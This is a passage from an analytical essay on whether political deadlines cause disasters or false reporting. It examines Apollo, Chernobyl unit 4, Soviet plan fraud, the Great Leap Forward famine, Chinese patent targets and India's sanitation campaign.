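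Several details in the board's report suggest hurry. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test, and four more pages that morning. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft without carrying out 113 significant engineering orders, and another 623 orders followed. Nobody had completed or signed the list of conditions for starting the test. The board decided that the late procedures had not contributed to the accident, but said poor design, workmanship and quality control had made the spacecraft unnecessarily dangerous.

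The senators said NASA had become complacent after using pure oxygen for years without a fire. Seamans agreed that six years of successful flights had made people less alert, according to Time's *Locking the Fire Doors*. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the board, testified in the Senate hearings, *Apollo Accident*, that he had never seen NASA knowingly sacrifice crew safety to an operational need. Haste could still have been a cause, since people in a hurry are more likely to miss a danger.

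The best evidence against the schedule comes from Webb. In November 1967 he told senators that the redesigned spacecraft included many changes based on new knowledge. Some of that knowledge came only after the fire, and the rest was knowledge NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example, without making clear whether NASA had known about that improvement before the fire. Webb was admitting that NASA had put off known improvements to protect its timetable, with almost three years left before Kennedy's date, though he was not saying that the deadline had caused the fire.

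NASA flew no astronauts for almost 21 months after the fire. Engineers designed a hatch that opened quickly, replaced much of the flammable material and adapted the cabin so that it could hold ordinary air on the launch pad. The work took longer than they had expected, and the first crewed flight slipped from March 1968 to October, a delay the senators did not fault.

Work on the rest of the programme continued, so the landing was delayed less than the spacecraft. Mueller put the delay to crewed flight at 18 months. Just before the fire, NASA had internally scheduled the first definite lunar mission for November 1968, only eight months before the actual landing. That schedule was probably optimistic, because by the end of 1966 managers were publicly saying that a landing before the second half of 1969 would be difficult.

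Two members of the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, wanted NASA to feel free to miss the date. They wrote in January 1968 that a delay into the next decade for the sake of safety "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". They described Kennedy's goal as "more incentive than directive".

### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

NASA had planned to work up to the Moon landing in stages. The main ship would first carry a crew in Earth orbit. Later crews would test it together with the lander, first near the Earth, then farther out and finally around the Moon. The lander for the second crewed flight reached Florida in June 1968 with many faults, and by August it seemed unlikely to fly before February or March 1969. Delaying the whole sequence until it was ready would make a landing by the end of 1969 unlikely.

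Low, who now managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed changing the order of the flights. The main ship would go into orbit around the Moon in December without a lander, while engineers kept repairing the lander on the ground. On the morning of 9 August he put the idea to Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's centre in Houston, and by mid-afternoon they were discussing it with von Braun in Alabama.

*The Apollo Spacecraft*, a NASA chronology, records that five days later Thomas Paine, NASA's deputy head, asked the senior managers for their views on the plan. Donald Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, said it was the only chance to get to the Moon before the end of 1969. Gilruth thought it carried the least risk of any Apollo plan. Von Braun said that once NASA had decided to put a crew on the third Saturn V, it did not matter how far they went. His argument was weak, because a crew in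 Earth orbit can come home quickly if something breaks, while a crew at the Moon is more than two days away.

The idea shocked Webb. He and Mueller allowed preparations to start, but would not commit to the Moon until the redesigned spacecraft had successfully carried a crew in Earth orbit. Apollo 7 did so in October, on an 11-day flight that met all its objectives. According to NASA, engineers had by then also worked on the faults in the rocket, finished the computer programs for a lunar flight and rehearsed the mission in simulations.

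Mueller was still uneasy in November. He thought the technical risks were probably acceptable, but warned Gilruth that the public might see "a precipitous, risky venture where the propaganda value is the only gain". After two days of reviews, Paine approved the flight on 11 November. Apollo 8 took off on 21 December and spent 20 hours orbiting the Moon.

The deadline was not the only reason for the change. *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979) reports that Low and a colleague had wanted a flight to lunar orbit since late 1967, to learn about navigation, communications and temperature control far from Earth. The Soviet Union also seemed close to sending cosmonauts around the Moon, though Logsdon finds little direct evidence that this influenced the managers. But Low recalled seeing no way to meet the deadline unless the third Saturn V flew in 1968.

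The Apollo 8 decision was uncomfortably similar to the one behind Soyuz 1. In both cases a test flight had gone badly, and managers, asked in turn, agreed to put a crew on the next one. As late as January 1968, NASA had planned a third Saturn V flight without a crew before clearing the rocket to carry astronauts. It dropped that uncrewed flight even though the second flight had gone wrong. By the strict definition, this is at least close to premature fielding.

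But NASA had much better evidence than Mishin's bureau. The Saturn V had flown well once, and engineers had traced the faults of the second flight. The Apollo spacecraft had just carried three men for 11 days, whereas no Soyuz had completed a flight without serious trouble. Low's plan would also have kept Apollo 8 in Earth orbit if Apollo 7 had failed.

Apollo 8 was lucky not to have an oxygen tank explode on the way to the Moon, as Apollo 13 did in 1970. The Apollo 13 crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lander, so the same failure on the way out would almost certainly have killed its crew.

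After Apollo 8, NASA could skip one of the planned tests and still rehearse everything else. Mueller wanted Apollo 10 to land on the Moon in May 1969. Others overruled him because its lander was too heavy and they wanted a full rehearsal first. They had time for one because seven months remained before the deadline.

### Slack, money and forgotten deadlines

If Kennedy had promised a landing in 1967, the Apollo 1 fire would have left NASA 11 months to meet the date, and it would have had to choose between a public failure and a hurried repair. NASA could not have met that date in any case, because no crew flew the lander in space until March 1969. Apollo needed nearly all the extra time Webb had asked for, so its success is better evidence for realistic dates than for ambitious ones.

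Webb also defended that margin when Kennedy asked in 1962 whether NASA could land in 1966. He answered that it would take "a crash, high-risk effort" with large and immediate budget increases. NASA kept working towards late 1967, two years ahead of the public deadline. If it had aimed for the end of 1969 from the start, the Apollo 1 fire might well have delayed the landing into the 1970s.

The Soviet Union also had a date, but gave its Moon programme much less support. It approved a landing only in 1964 and never funded it properly, while rival organisations fought over the work. It had also planned to send cosmonauts around the Moon in autumn 1967, according to Inside Science's *Yuri Gagarin's Space Shot Heard Round the World* (2021), and Logsdon links that plan to the anniversary of the Revolution. The anniversary passed without the flight. A year later an uncrewed test had several failures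 that would have killed anyone aboard, and the leadership never approved a flight with cosmonauts. A date was clearly not enough, but the two countries differed in too many ways for this comparison to separate the effect of money from the effect of slack.

People also remember Apollo because it worked. In 1970 the American Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, to mark 200 years of independence. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush said that Americans should stand on Mars before the 50th anniversary of the first Moon landing, but Congress provided almost none of the money. Both goals imitated Apollo, and neither was met. Anyone who judges deadlines by the famous projects that met them, or by recent successes such as the reactors of July 2026, will overestimate how often deadlines work. People can also overestimate the danger of deadlines, because one that ends in a fatal accident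 is easier to remember than one that a government quietly drops.

Even when a deadline works, it gets only the stated goal finished. Webb had wanted Apollo to give the United States a lasting lead in space, and he told Kennedy that a landing alone would not achieve this. In January 1970, less than six months after the landing, NASA suspended production of the Saturn V.

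## The view that the date is not the real cause

Some engineers and accident investigators argue that fatal accidents blamed on deadlines would have happened whatever the date, because of dangerous designs, secrecy about earlier faults and pay that rewarded output. In their view, people notice the date afterwards because it is public and easy to remember, while a technical cause such as a control rod fault is harder to explain. Vasily Mishin took this position on Soyuz 1 when he denied that deadlines had anything to do with his deputies' mistakes.

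One argument for this view is that a serious accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, so anyone who wants to blame a date can probably find at least one hurried decision. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's report *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually known as INSAG-7, lists nine broad problems behind the 1986 disaster. The list does not include a political date. It includes pressure to produce electricity, but only as something that a weak regulator could not resist.

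### How often a date would match by chance

Political calendars are also crowded. Suppose a state marks eight occasions a year, such as holidays, party meetings and the ends of plan periods, and the two weeks before each count as rushed. If these periods do not overlap, they cover 8 × 14 = 112 days, or 31 percent of the year. An accident unrelated to the calendar would still have a 31 percent chance of falling in one of them.

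A chance match is more likely if people can choose between several dates. A power station has a date when it entered service and a date when it failed. If each has a 31 percent chance of falling in a rushed period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69², or about 52 percent. Both dates fall in rushed periods for Chernobyl's unit 4, which began supplying power 11 days before the end of 1983 and exploded five days before May Day 1986. The May Day match is probably a coincidence, because the unit was shutting down for planned maintenance when it exploded.

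A single match is therefore weak evidence. Ten accidents would be more informative, since about three should fall in rushed periods by chance, and six or more would do so only about 5 percent of the time. But these figures apply only where officials spread their projects evenly over the year, not where they often schedule openings for holidays.

Suppose officials time 120 out of 200 openings to political dates, and 5 percent of openings lead to an accident whatever the date. Six of the ten accidents will be in projects timed to a political date, so someone who studies only the accidents will conclude that such dates are dangerous. But officials also timed 114 of the 190 successful openings to political dates, which is the same 60 percent. People rarely count the successes because nobody holds inquiries into them.

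The calendar very probably affected when Chernobyl's four units opened. *Chornobylske dosie KGB* (Bazhan, Kohut and Boriak, 2020), a collection of documents from the Ukrainian KGB, dates the start-up of the first unit to September 1977, the second to December 1978 and the third to December 1981. It dates the handover of unit 4 to November 1983, but the IAEA and most other sources give December. Using the December date, three of the four units opened in that month. If start-ups were spread evenly over the year, the chance of at least three out of four falling in December would be about 1 in 460.

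It is unclear whether year-end deadlines made the Chernobyl reactors more dangerous. Only one of the three units that opened in December exploded, and a serious accident in 1982, which released radioactive material outside the plant, happened at unit 1, which had opened in September. Four units are too few to compare accident rates, but looking only at unit 4 leaves out both the accident at unit 1 and the two December units that did not explode.

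### The signature of 31 December

Unit 4 is still a good test of this view because a specific document connects the end of the year to a missing safety test. The unit began supplying power on 20 December 1983. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, found this remarkable because about six months usually passed between the end of construction and the start of operation. On 31 December the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a declaration that all the tests had succeeded. Without it, thousands of employees would have missed bonuses worth up to three months' pay, as well as other extras.

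Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist who wrote about the disaster, said officials commonly declared projects ready in order to meet the plan, on the understanding that somebody would fix the remaining problems as soon as possible.

At least one of the tests had not succeeded. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity. If unit 4 lost its outside power supply, its emergency diesel generators would take some time to start. In 1976 the reactor's chief designer had proposed filling the gap with the turbine, which could power some of the pumps as it slowed after its steam supply stopped. Engineers called this the rundown, and they needed to test whether it would provide enough electricity for long enough.

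The evidence for the signature comes from the verdict in the 1987 trial of Bryukhanov and five other men. The court had reason to focus on the plant's managers because none of the reactor's designers was on trial. The judge blamed "an atmosphere of lack of control and lack of responsibility" and said that staff had played cards and dominoes on shift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps*.

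The evidence that the test was missing is stronger. A Soviet safety commission that was much more sympathetic to the staff also found that unit 4 had gone into service without it, and said that checks before operation should include such tests. The IAEA published the commission's findings with INSAG-7. Unit 4 was therefore fielded prematurely, and if the court described the declaration correctly, it was also a case of false reporting.

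The bonuses were only one of the plant's incentives. According to notes of a meeting of the Soviet Politburo (1986), the Communist Party's leading committee, Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's investigation, said the director received double his salary for producing the planned amount of electricity. Other employees' pay also depended on output. These rewards applied all year, so they support the view that the incentives mattered more than the date.

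### A test that kept failing

Engineers had tried the rundown on unit 3 in 1982 and found that the turbine could not supply the required current for long enough. When Bryukhanov signed for unit 4 the following year, the plant already had evidence that the system did not work as designed.

The engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. In the 1985 test the voltage fell too quickly, so they developed two new voltage regulators and planned to test them in 1986, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The test on the night of the disaster was the latest in this series, and some of the delay after 1983 came from a technical problem that signing a document could not have solved.

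Other reactors of Unit 4's type, the RBMK, had also entered service without the rundown test, according to Chornobyl NPP, the enterprise that runs the closed station. Only Chernobyl's engineers tried to complete the test later.

If units skipped the test regardless of when they opened, a December deadline cannot explain why unit 4 skipped it. This pattern is the best evidence that the end-of-1983 deadline was not the reason. The whole industry more likely treated the test as something it could do later.

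The people who accepted new units had little reason to object. When Politburo member Andrei Gromyko asked who carried out the final inspection of a nuclear power station, Shcherbina said a state commission approved by the Ministry of Energy did. That ministry also owned Chernobyl and needed its electricity.

A possible reply is that all the units had planned dates, so pressure to meet them could have led the whole industry to accept reactors with tests missing. Comparing units that were all under the same pressure would not reveal its effect. But the cause would then be a planning system that lasted for decades, which is close to what people who blame the regime already believe.

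### What made the reactor explode

The RBMK had two faults that made it unstable. The first was that when more of its cooling water boiled, the chain reaction could speed up and boil still more water. This happened because water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer.

The second fault was in the control rods, which should have stopped the reaction. Most of them had graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

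An ordinary shortage of electricity disrupted the preparations for the test more than any political date did. The staff planned to run the test on the afternoon of 25 April 1986, but the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to wait, and the unit kept running at half power until after 11 p.m. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that another power station had started up late. The delay left the test to the night shift, which was less experienced and, according to WISE International, had not received the explanations given to the earlier shifts.

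Shortly after midnight the reactor's power fell almost to zero, for reasons that investigators could not establish. The operators managed to raise it to 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was building up, so they had to pull out most of the control rods to keep the reactor going. Later calculations showed that they had left in the equivalent of about eight rods, when the rules required at least 15.

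At 1:23:04 a.m. the staff cut off the steam to the turbine and the rundown began. Thirty-six seconds later they pressed the button to shut the reactor down, and the rods started to move. Three seconds after that, the instruments registered a surge in power, and within a few more seconds the reactor exploded.

The advisory group thought the rods were probably a decisive factor. Engineers at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania, had discovered the fault in 1983, the year Bryukhanov signed his declaration. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he never did. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it.

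The secrecy continued after the explosion. In July 1986 Shcherbina told the Politburo that the rods could make the reaction stronger when they first moved in. The following month, Soviet experts explained the accident to an international meeting in Vienna, but they left this out and blamed the operators. The advisory group accepted their account in its first report. Six years later, INSAG-7 put more weight on the design and on a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, though it still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged".

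The Soviet safety commission argued that a similar disaster could have begun without any action by the staff. A power supply fault could have caused a reactor at full power to reduce its output automatically. If the reactor had started with the equivalent of 26 rods inserted, which the rules allowed, it could have had fewer than 15 about an hour later. Shutting it down at that point could have had the same result as on 26 April.

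### Whether the unfinished test mattered

Dyatlov argued that the test was irrelevant. In a second article for Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he wrote that the flow of water fell by only 10 percent during the rundown and that the automatic controls handled the change. The records showed no rise in power before someone pressed the shutdown button. If the staff had cancelled the test at the last moment and shut the reactor down, he said, "the result would have been just the same".

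INSAG-7 disagrees with Dyatlov about the pumps. The advisory group thought that more of the water turned to steam as the pumps slowed, and that this was "at least in part the cause of the accident". Dyatlov had a personal stake in the question, because he had drawn up the test programme and gone to prison for his part in the disaster. But he gave a figure for the effect and pointed to the power record, and the advisory group admitted that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge.

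Even if Dyatlov was right about the last 36 seconds, the test could have mattered an hour earlier. When the power collapsed at 00:28, the operators could have shut down the reactor, which was due to stop for maintenance anyway. They raised the power again partly because they still had a test to run. The Soviet commission considered the drop and the later increase "largely to blame" for the disaster.

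This argument is plausible, but two things weaken it. The staff also wanted to measure the turbine's vibrations, which they did at other shutdowns too, so they might have raised the power even without the rundown test. It is also uncertain whether shutting the reactor down at 00:28 would have been safe, because the commission knew of no calculations of how power was distributed inside the reactor between then and the explosion.

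The age of the fuel is a stronger link to the signature. In an RBMK with fresh fuel, extra steam slowed the reaction. The reactor started with about 240 additional absorbers, and as the fuel burned up and staff removed them, extra steam began to speed the reaction up. By April 1986 only one of these absorbers was left in unit 4, and about three-quarters of its fuel assemblies were still from the first load. Dyatlov cited research suggesting that an RBMK was more dangerous at this stage than later, when operators were regularly replacing old fuel with new.

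If officials had refused to accept unit 4 into service until the rundown test succeeded, engineers would have run the test when the reactor was much safer. Because officials accepted the unit in 1983, engineers ran the test when the reactor was close to its most dangerous condition. Dyatlov's own account of the fuel is a good reason to think the timing of the test mattered, even if he was right that the test did not trigger the explosion.

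The signature therefore allowed unit 4 to operate with an unproven safety system, which engineers had to test later, when the reactor was older and less stable. To that extent it probably contributed to the disaster. But it did not cause the reactor's faults or the secrecy about them, and a reactor with those faults could have exploded during some other shutdown. It is also unclear whether the year-end deadline caused officials to skip the test, since they had accepted other units without it. The bonuses better explain why Bryukhanov signed on 31 December than why the test was missing.

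Dyatlov's 1991 claim that the design was "the sole reason" for the disaster also goes too far. The design was a necessary cause, since a better one would have prevented the explosion, but the crew might also have prevented it by stopping when the power collapsed, or the regulator by keeping the unit closed.

### How to separate the date from the regime

The plant's first two units provide some better evidence about deadlines. The government first wanted unit 1 to open in 1974, then moved the date to 1975. The builders later pledged to start it on 22 December 1976, the annual holiday for Soviet power workers. In May 1976 the energy minister, Petro Neporozhny, demanded a start that year "at any price", according to a KGB source.

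In July a local KGB officer warned his superiors that a December start was impossible and unacceptable, because starting the reactor in winter with the building work unfinished could cause radioactive contamination. The unit opened in September 1977. Bazhan and colleagues think the leadership probably listened to the warnings, though the builders may have been unable to finish in time. Either way, a political deadline passed without the reactor starting, in the same country, at the same plant and with the same type of reactor.

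KGB reports on Unit 2 support the opposite view, with fairly direct evidence that hurry led to worse work. In December 1978, as the unit went into service, the KGB reported that some managers were knowingly breaking building rules because they thought only about handing the work over faster. Agents also said that the head of construction planned to bury foundations with waterproofing damaged in many places, to hide the defects. But these defects were in a different unit from the one that exploded, and the editors warn that KGB officers had their own careers and interests to consider when they wrote reports.

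A fair test of this view would compare many Soviet power units of the same design. Researchers could list the required tests that had not been done when each unit opened, and check whether units opened in the last two weeks of the year had missed more. The design, regulator and secrecy would be much the same for both groups, so a difference would point towards the date as a cause. Researchers would also need to count faults over several years, because Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded 28 months after it opened. A study that looked only for accidents near the end of a year would miss any harm the deadline had done there.

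Even this comparison could mislead. Troubled projects are more likely to run late, and late projects are more likely to end up in the December rush, so the December units might have been worse regardless of the deadline. A better study would look at units whose dates moved for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as a change in the national plan. Statistical studies of decisions such as drug approvals can get closer to this, because there are far more approvals than reactors.

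Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the pace of building. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister responsible for reactor safety, told the Politburo that the country should stop building a unit every year because the pace exhausted people. Tired builders and inspectors could miss problems in any month. Moving a unit's opening from December to March would not help them much if the next unit was still due a year later.

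For unit 4, the most useful evidence would be the papers from the last weeks of 1983. If they showed that someone had asked to postpone the opening until the rundown test succeeded, and that a superior had refused because of the plan or the bonuses, there would be a strong case that the date was to blame. If they showed that nobody had thought the test worth waiting for, it would be reasonable to conclude that unit 4 would have opened without a successful test in any month.

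## The view that plan deadlines mainly corrupt reporting

Economists and historians who study planned economies tend to expect the usual result of a plan deadline to be a false report, or an accurate one in which much of the output counted is useless. Witnesses can see whether a rocket has launched, but most plan targets are quantities, such as tonnes of steel or square metres of housing, and the manager who has to produce them also writes the report. Making up a shortfall takes workers and materials that the manager may not have, whereas changing the report takes only the cooperation of a few colleagues.

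People who hold this view can accept that haste helped to kill Komarov, but they would add that spacecraft were an unusual case. The Soviet Union launched few new spacecraft, while tens of thousands of its farms and factories had plans to meet.

### Why targets reward lying

According to *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a study of Soviet accounting fraud, a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent. Other managers lost money too. Producing far more than the plan was also unwise, because planners would then raise the next target. The sensible course was to report just over 100 percent of the plan every time, whatever the factory had made.

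Managers who lied did much the same. In 16 of the frauds that Harrison studied, the records give the percentage the manager claimed. The lowest was 100 percent and the median was 100.9.

Managers could also try to meet the plan by storming. Supplies arrived late and unpredictably, so a factory might do little in the first ten days of a month and then work nights and weekends at the end. Storming produced real goods, but tired workers made them in a hurry, and managers had little reason to want strict inspections on the last day of the month.

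If storming was not enough, a manager could "prolong" the month by counting goods finished in the first days of the next one. The number of units borrowed this way grows each month that the factory falls short. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 units a month but can make only 98. In the first month it borrows 2 units from the second. In the second month it must make those 2 units first, which leaves 96 towards the new target, so it borrows 4. By the sixth month it is borrowing 12 units, or nearly four days' work. The manager must then keep lying or admit to a shortfall six times as large as the first.

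On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had fulfilled the month's plan, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to do. The regional party secretary told the factory's director to catch up by 5 October instead of reporting the factory. The factory claimed 100.3 percent for September but finished on 15 October. Meanwhile, the minister had congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came to light.

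The party secretary had reason to help, since his reputation depended on the region's factories meeting their plans. Customers often kept quiet as well, to stay on good terms with a supplier they would need again. Several people might therefore vouch for a false report, including some whose job was to check it.

### Evidence from interviews and archives

For decades the main evidence came from people who had left the Soviet Union. The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and officials for his book *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They told him that people rarely risked the great crime of "taking a figure out of the air" but frequently counted output from the next period early. Later interviewers also heard that small lies were common and large ones rare. But most emigrants had held junior posts and often knew about frauds only at second hand.

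Harrison used two sets of secret records instead. The first contains summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown on false accounting in 1946 and 1947. The second contains 101 investigations by the Communist Party's control commission from 1943 to 1962. The investigators considered 88 of these cases proven.

Where the records give a figure, managers hid an average shortfall of 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party's cases. The party's cases lasted between seven and eight months on average. These large frauds do not contradict Berliner's witnesses, because small ones were unlikely to reach Moscow. Harrison infers that far more small frauds went unreported, but his estimate is rough and relies partly on surveys of scientists, in which 2 percent admitted to inventing data and 34 percent to lesser malpractice.

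Punishment was usually light. About four in five of the party's cases ended with the offender moving to another job or receiving a milder penalty. Harrison thinks this leniency made some sense for the leadership, because experienced managers were scarce and punishing them could mean admitting that the plan had been impossible. During the crackdown, however, the courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in its first four months, and four people received death sentences. In most years, though, managers could reasonably expect to get away with fraud.

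The types of fraud in the party's cases give this view some support. In 21 cases managers borrowed output from a later period, and in 23 they worked with buyers to fake deliveries or sell the same goods to the state twice. Another 15 cases were simpler frauds, such as passing off unfinished or substandard goods. Only frauds of this last kind would have put bad products into use, and not all of them did. However, Harrison could not classify 31 cases, and he suspects many of them were simple frauds too.

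A bigger difficulty is that these are records of fraud, so we cannot use them to compare how often plan deadlines led to false reports with how often they led to premature deployment. A factory that rushed out a dangerous machine on 31 December and reported it accurately would not appear in them. The archives are good evidence that plan targets often corrupted reporting, but not that this was the main harm.

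### The Great Leap Forward

The worst case of false reporting under a plan took place in China. In November 1957 Khrushchev promised to overtake the American economy in 15 years, and Mao Zedong answered that China would overtake Britain in steel in the same time. The next year Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise industrial and farm output quickly.

In August 1958 China's leadership called for 10.7 million tonnes of steel that year, twice the output of 1957, with only four months left. Tens of millions of people built or worked small furnaces, and many villagers melted down their pots and tools. The government announced output of 11 million tonnes, but about 3 million tonnes was too poor to use, so usable output was only about half again as much as in 1957. The campaign also took farmers away from the harvest.

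In farming, local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites" after Sputnik. One county in Guangxi claimed to have grown 65 tonnes of rice on a fifteenth of a hectare, more than 100 times a good modern yield. Its farmers had moved plants from many other fields into one. Mao praised such records, which helped him silence colleagues who opposed the campaign. Reported national grain output was 88 percent too high in 1958 and 59 percent too high in 1959, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025).

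The exaggeration was dangerous because the state used reported harvests to decide how much grain to take. It required local officials to buy 80 to 90 percent of the surplus, the grain beyond what farmers needed for themselves. Suppose a district grows 100 tonnes and needs 75 for food and seed. If the state takes 80 percent of the true surplus, it takes 20 tonnes and leaves 80. If officials report a harvest of 150 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 75, so the state takes 60 tonnes and leaves 40, which is 35 fewer than the district needs.

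Between 1957 and 1959 the state increased the grain it took by 40 percent, while the harvest fell by 13 percent. When officials could not find the grain they had promised, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and denied them rations. Estimates of deaths in the 1959–1961 famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

### How much of the famine false reports caused

The central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests, which conveniently drew attention away from its own policies. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) offers an explanation of the famine that would hold even if every official had been honest. The state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, often two or more years old, and could not easily reduce it when a harvest failed.

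They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20 percent. The state sets fixed quotas that would leave all three places with the same amount on average, so it takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year A grows 200 tonnes and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. The more productive region is left 6 tonnes short of what it needs, even though nobody has lied about the harvest.

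In China, too, more people died during the famine where farms were more productive, although in most years there was no clear relationship between a province's death rate and how much food it grew per person. Official harvest figures might have been false, so Meng and colleagues estimated production in 19 provinces from weather, land and population. They also used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year in 511 counties, and found a similar pattern.

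Meng and colleagues calculate that rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. They think false reports could have made the problem worse, but do not treat them as a rival explanation. Their model bases the 1959 quotas on harvests up to 1957, before the worst exaggeration, so the false reports of 1958 play little part in it. In the view of He and Wu, those reports did raise the quotas. The 40 percent rise in grain collection is consistent with both explanations, because rigid quotas based on optimistic forecasts could also have risen quickly.

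The two papers also differ on how much food was left. Meng and colleagues estimate that the countryside kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, almost three times the 804 they think necessary to prevent mass deaths. They conclude that unequal distribution was essential to the famine. He and Wu treat 165 kilograms of grain a year, or about 1,600 calories a day, as bare subsistence, and find that the average county fell below this during the famine. It seems doubtful that people could survive for months on 804 calories a day, but distribution must have mattered a great deal by either standard, since death rates varied so much between places.

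Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure the role of ambition by comparing provinces according to their leaders' rank. They argued that alternate members of the party's Central Committee had more to gain from pleasing Mao than full members, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges, while full members had little prospect of rising further. They reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. They said political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

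These figures are no longer safe to use. *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article they come from may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had used a different method, comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between the two kinds of membership, and again found that alternate members took more grain. Comparing officials so close in rank is a better design, but the idea still needs support from someone working with independent data.

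He and Wu tested whether fear, rather than ambition, drove local officials. In 1957 and 1958 the party purged people it called rightists, many of them local officials who had criticised its policies. They counted the victims of this purge in about 1,400 counties. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with too little grain than one with 55, and its death rate during the famine was about 8 percent higher. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, had no such effect.

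Counties with more victims were also more likely to announce record yields in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. This result is statistically weaker than those for grain and deaths. It suggests that fear encouraged officials to lie, but they could also have responded to fear by taking more grain without exaggerating the harvest first.

False reports very probably contributed to the famine, though nobody has a reliable figure for their share of the deaths. The reports were so dangerous because farmers could not refuse to hand over grain and the leadership would not listen to corrections. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised concerns in July 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the state took even more grain that autumn.

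### Patents in China

Chinese patent targets are a much less deadly case, and outsiders can check the results. The five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 called for 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and China reached 6.3. The next plan called for 12 by 2020, and China reached 15.8. Nobody needed to falsify these totals, because local governments could pay people to apply for patents, sometimes more than it cost to apply.

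In a 2015 study, Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi matched patents to data on large and medium-sized Chinese companies. They found that subsidies had increased the number of patents by more than 30 percent and encouraged companies to apply for narrower ones, which protect less. But companies that spent more on research still obtained more patents, so the count was still somewhat informative.

Patent applications also showed a version of storming. In a 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, Zhen Sun and colleagues described a rush of applications at the end of each year and linked it to government targets. Inventions are not naturally more likely to be ready in December, so the rush is fairly direct evidence that the calendar affected behaviour.

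One way to judge a patent's value is to see whether its owner keeps paying to renew it. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that owners had given up 91 percent of the Chinese design patents granted in 2013 and 61 percent of the utility models, which cover smaller technical improvements. For invention patents, which undergo a proper examination, the figure was 37 percent. Only invention patents counted towards the five-year plan's target, so the two higher figures are weak evidence of whether China met it in substance. Design patents and utility models did count towards a separate goal of 2 million applications a year by 2015.

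After two five-year plans, officials recognised that the old count was rewarding the wrong thing and changed the target. The plan for 2021 to 2025 counts only "high-value" invention patents, such as those that owners have kept for more than ten years or also registered abroad. In 2021 the patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications that June and to end the remaining subsidies by 2025.

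### Toilets in India

On 2 October 2014 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, launched the Swachh Bharat (Clean India) Mission, a sanitation campaign. It aimed to end open defecation by 2 October 2019, the 150th anniversary of Mahatma Gandhi's birth. The goal was important in itself because open defecation spreads disease. According to official figures, the share of rural households with a toilet rose from 39 percent to 100 percent, and on the anniversary Modi declared rural India free of open defecation.

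Independent surveys found lower toilet coverage than the campaign reported. The National Statistical Office interviewed more than 100,000 households in the second half of 2018 and found that 71 percent of rural households had access to a toilet, while the campaign's figure that October was about 95 percent. The National Family Health Survey, with fieldwork from June 2019 to 2021, found that 26 percent of rural households still had no toilet to use.

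The government disputed the lower figures, arguing that the statistical office had asked people about state benefits before asking about toilets, which could have led some to say they had no toilet in the hope of getting help to build one. A separate survey for the government in 2018 and 2019 found that 93 percent of rural households had access to a toilet. Question order may explain part of the gap, but the family health survey makes complete coverage hard to believe.

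Part of the difference arose because officials measured progress against a 2012 list of households, so a district could reach 100 percent while families missing from the list had no toilet. This was close to a narrowed milestone. Village councils declared themselves free of open defecation, and the officials who checked them usually worked for districts with the same target.

A toilet also does no good if people do not use it. Aashish Gupta and colleagues surveyed the same rural households in four northern states in 2014 and 2018. The share of households with a latrine rose from 37 to 71 percent, and the share of people defecating in the open fell from 70 to 44 percent. But among people whose household had a latrine, 23 percent still defecated in the open, the same share as in 2014. In Rajasthan, which had already declared itself free of open defecation, 53 percent of rural people still practised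 it.

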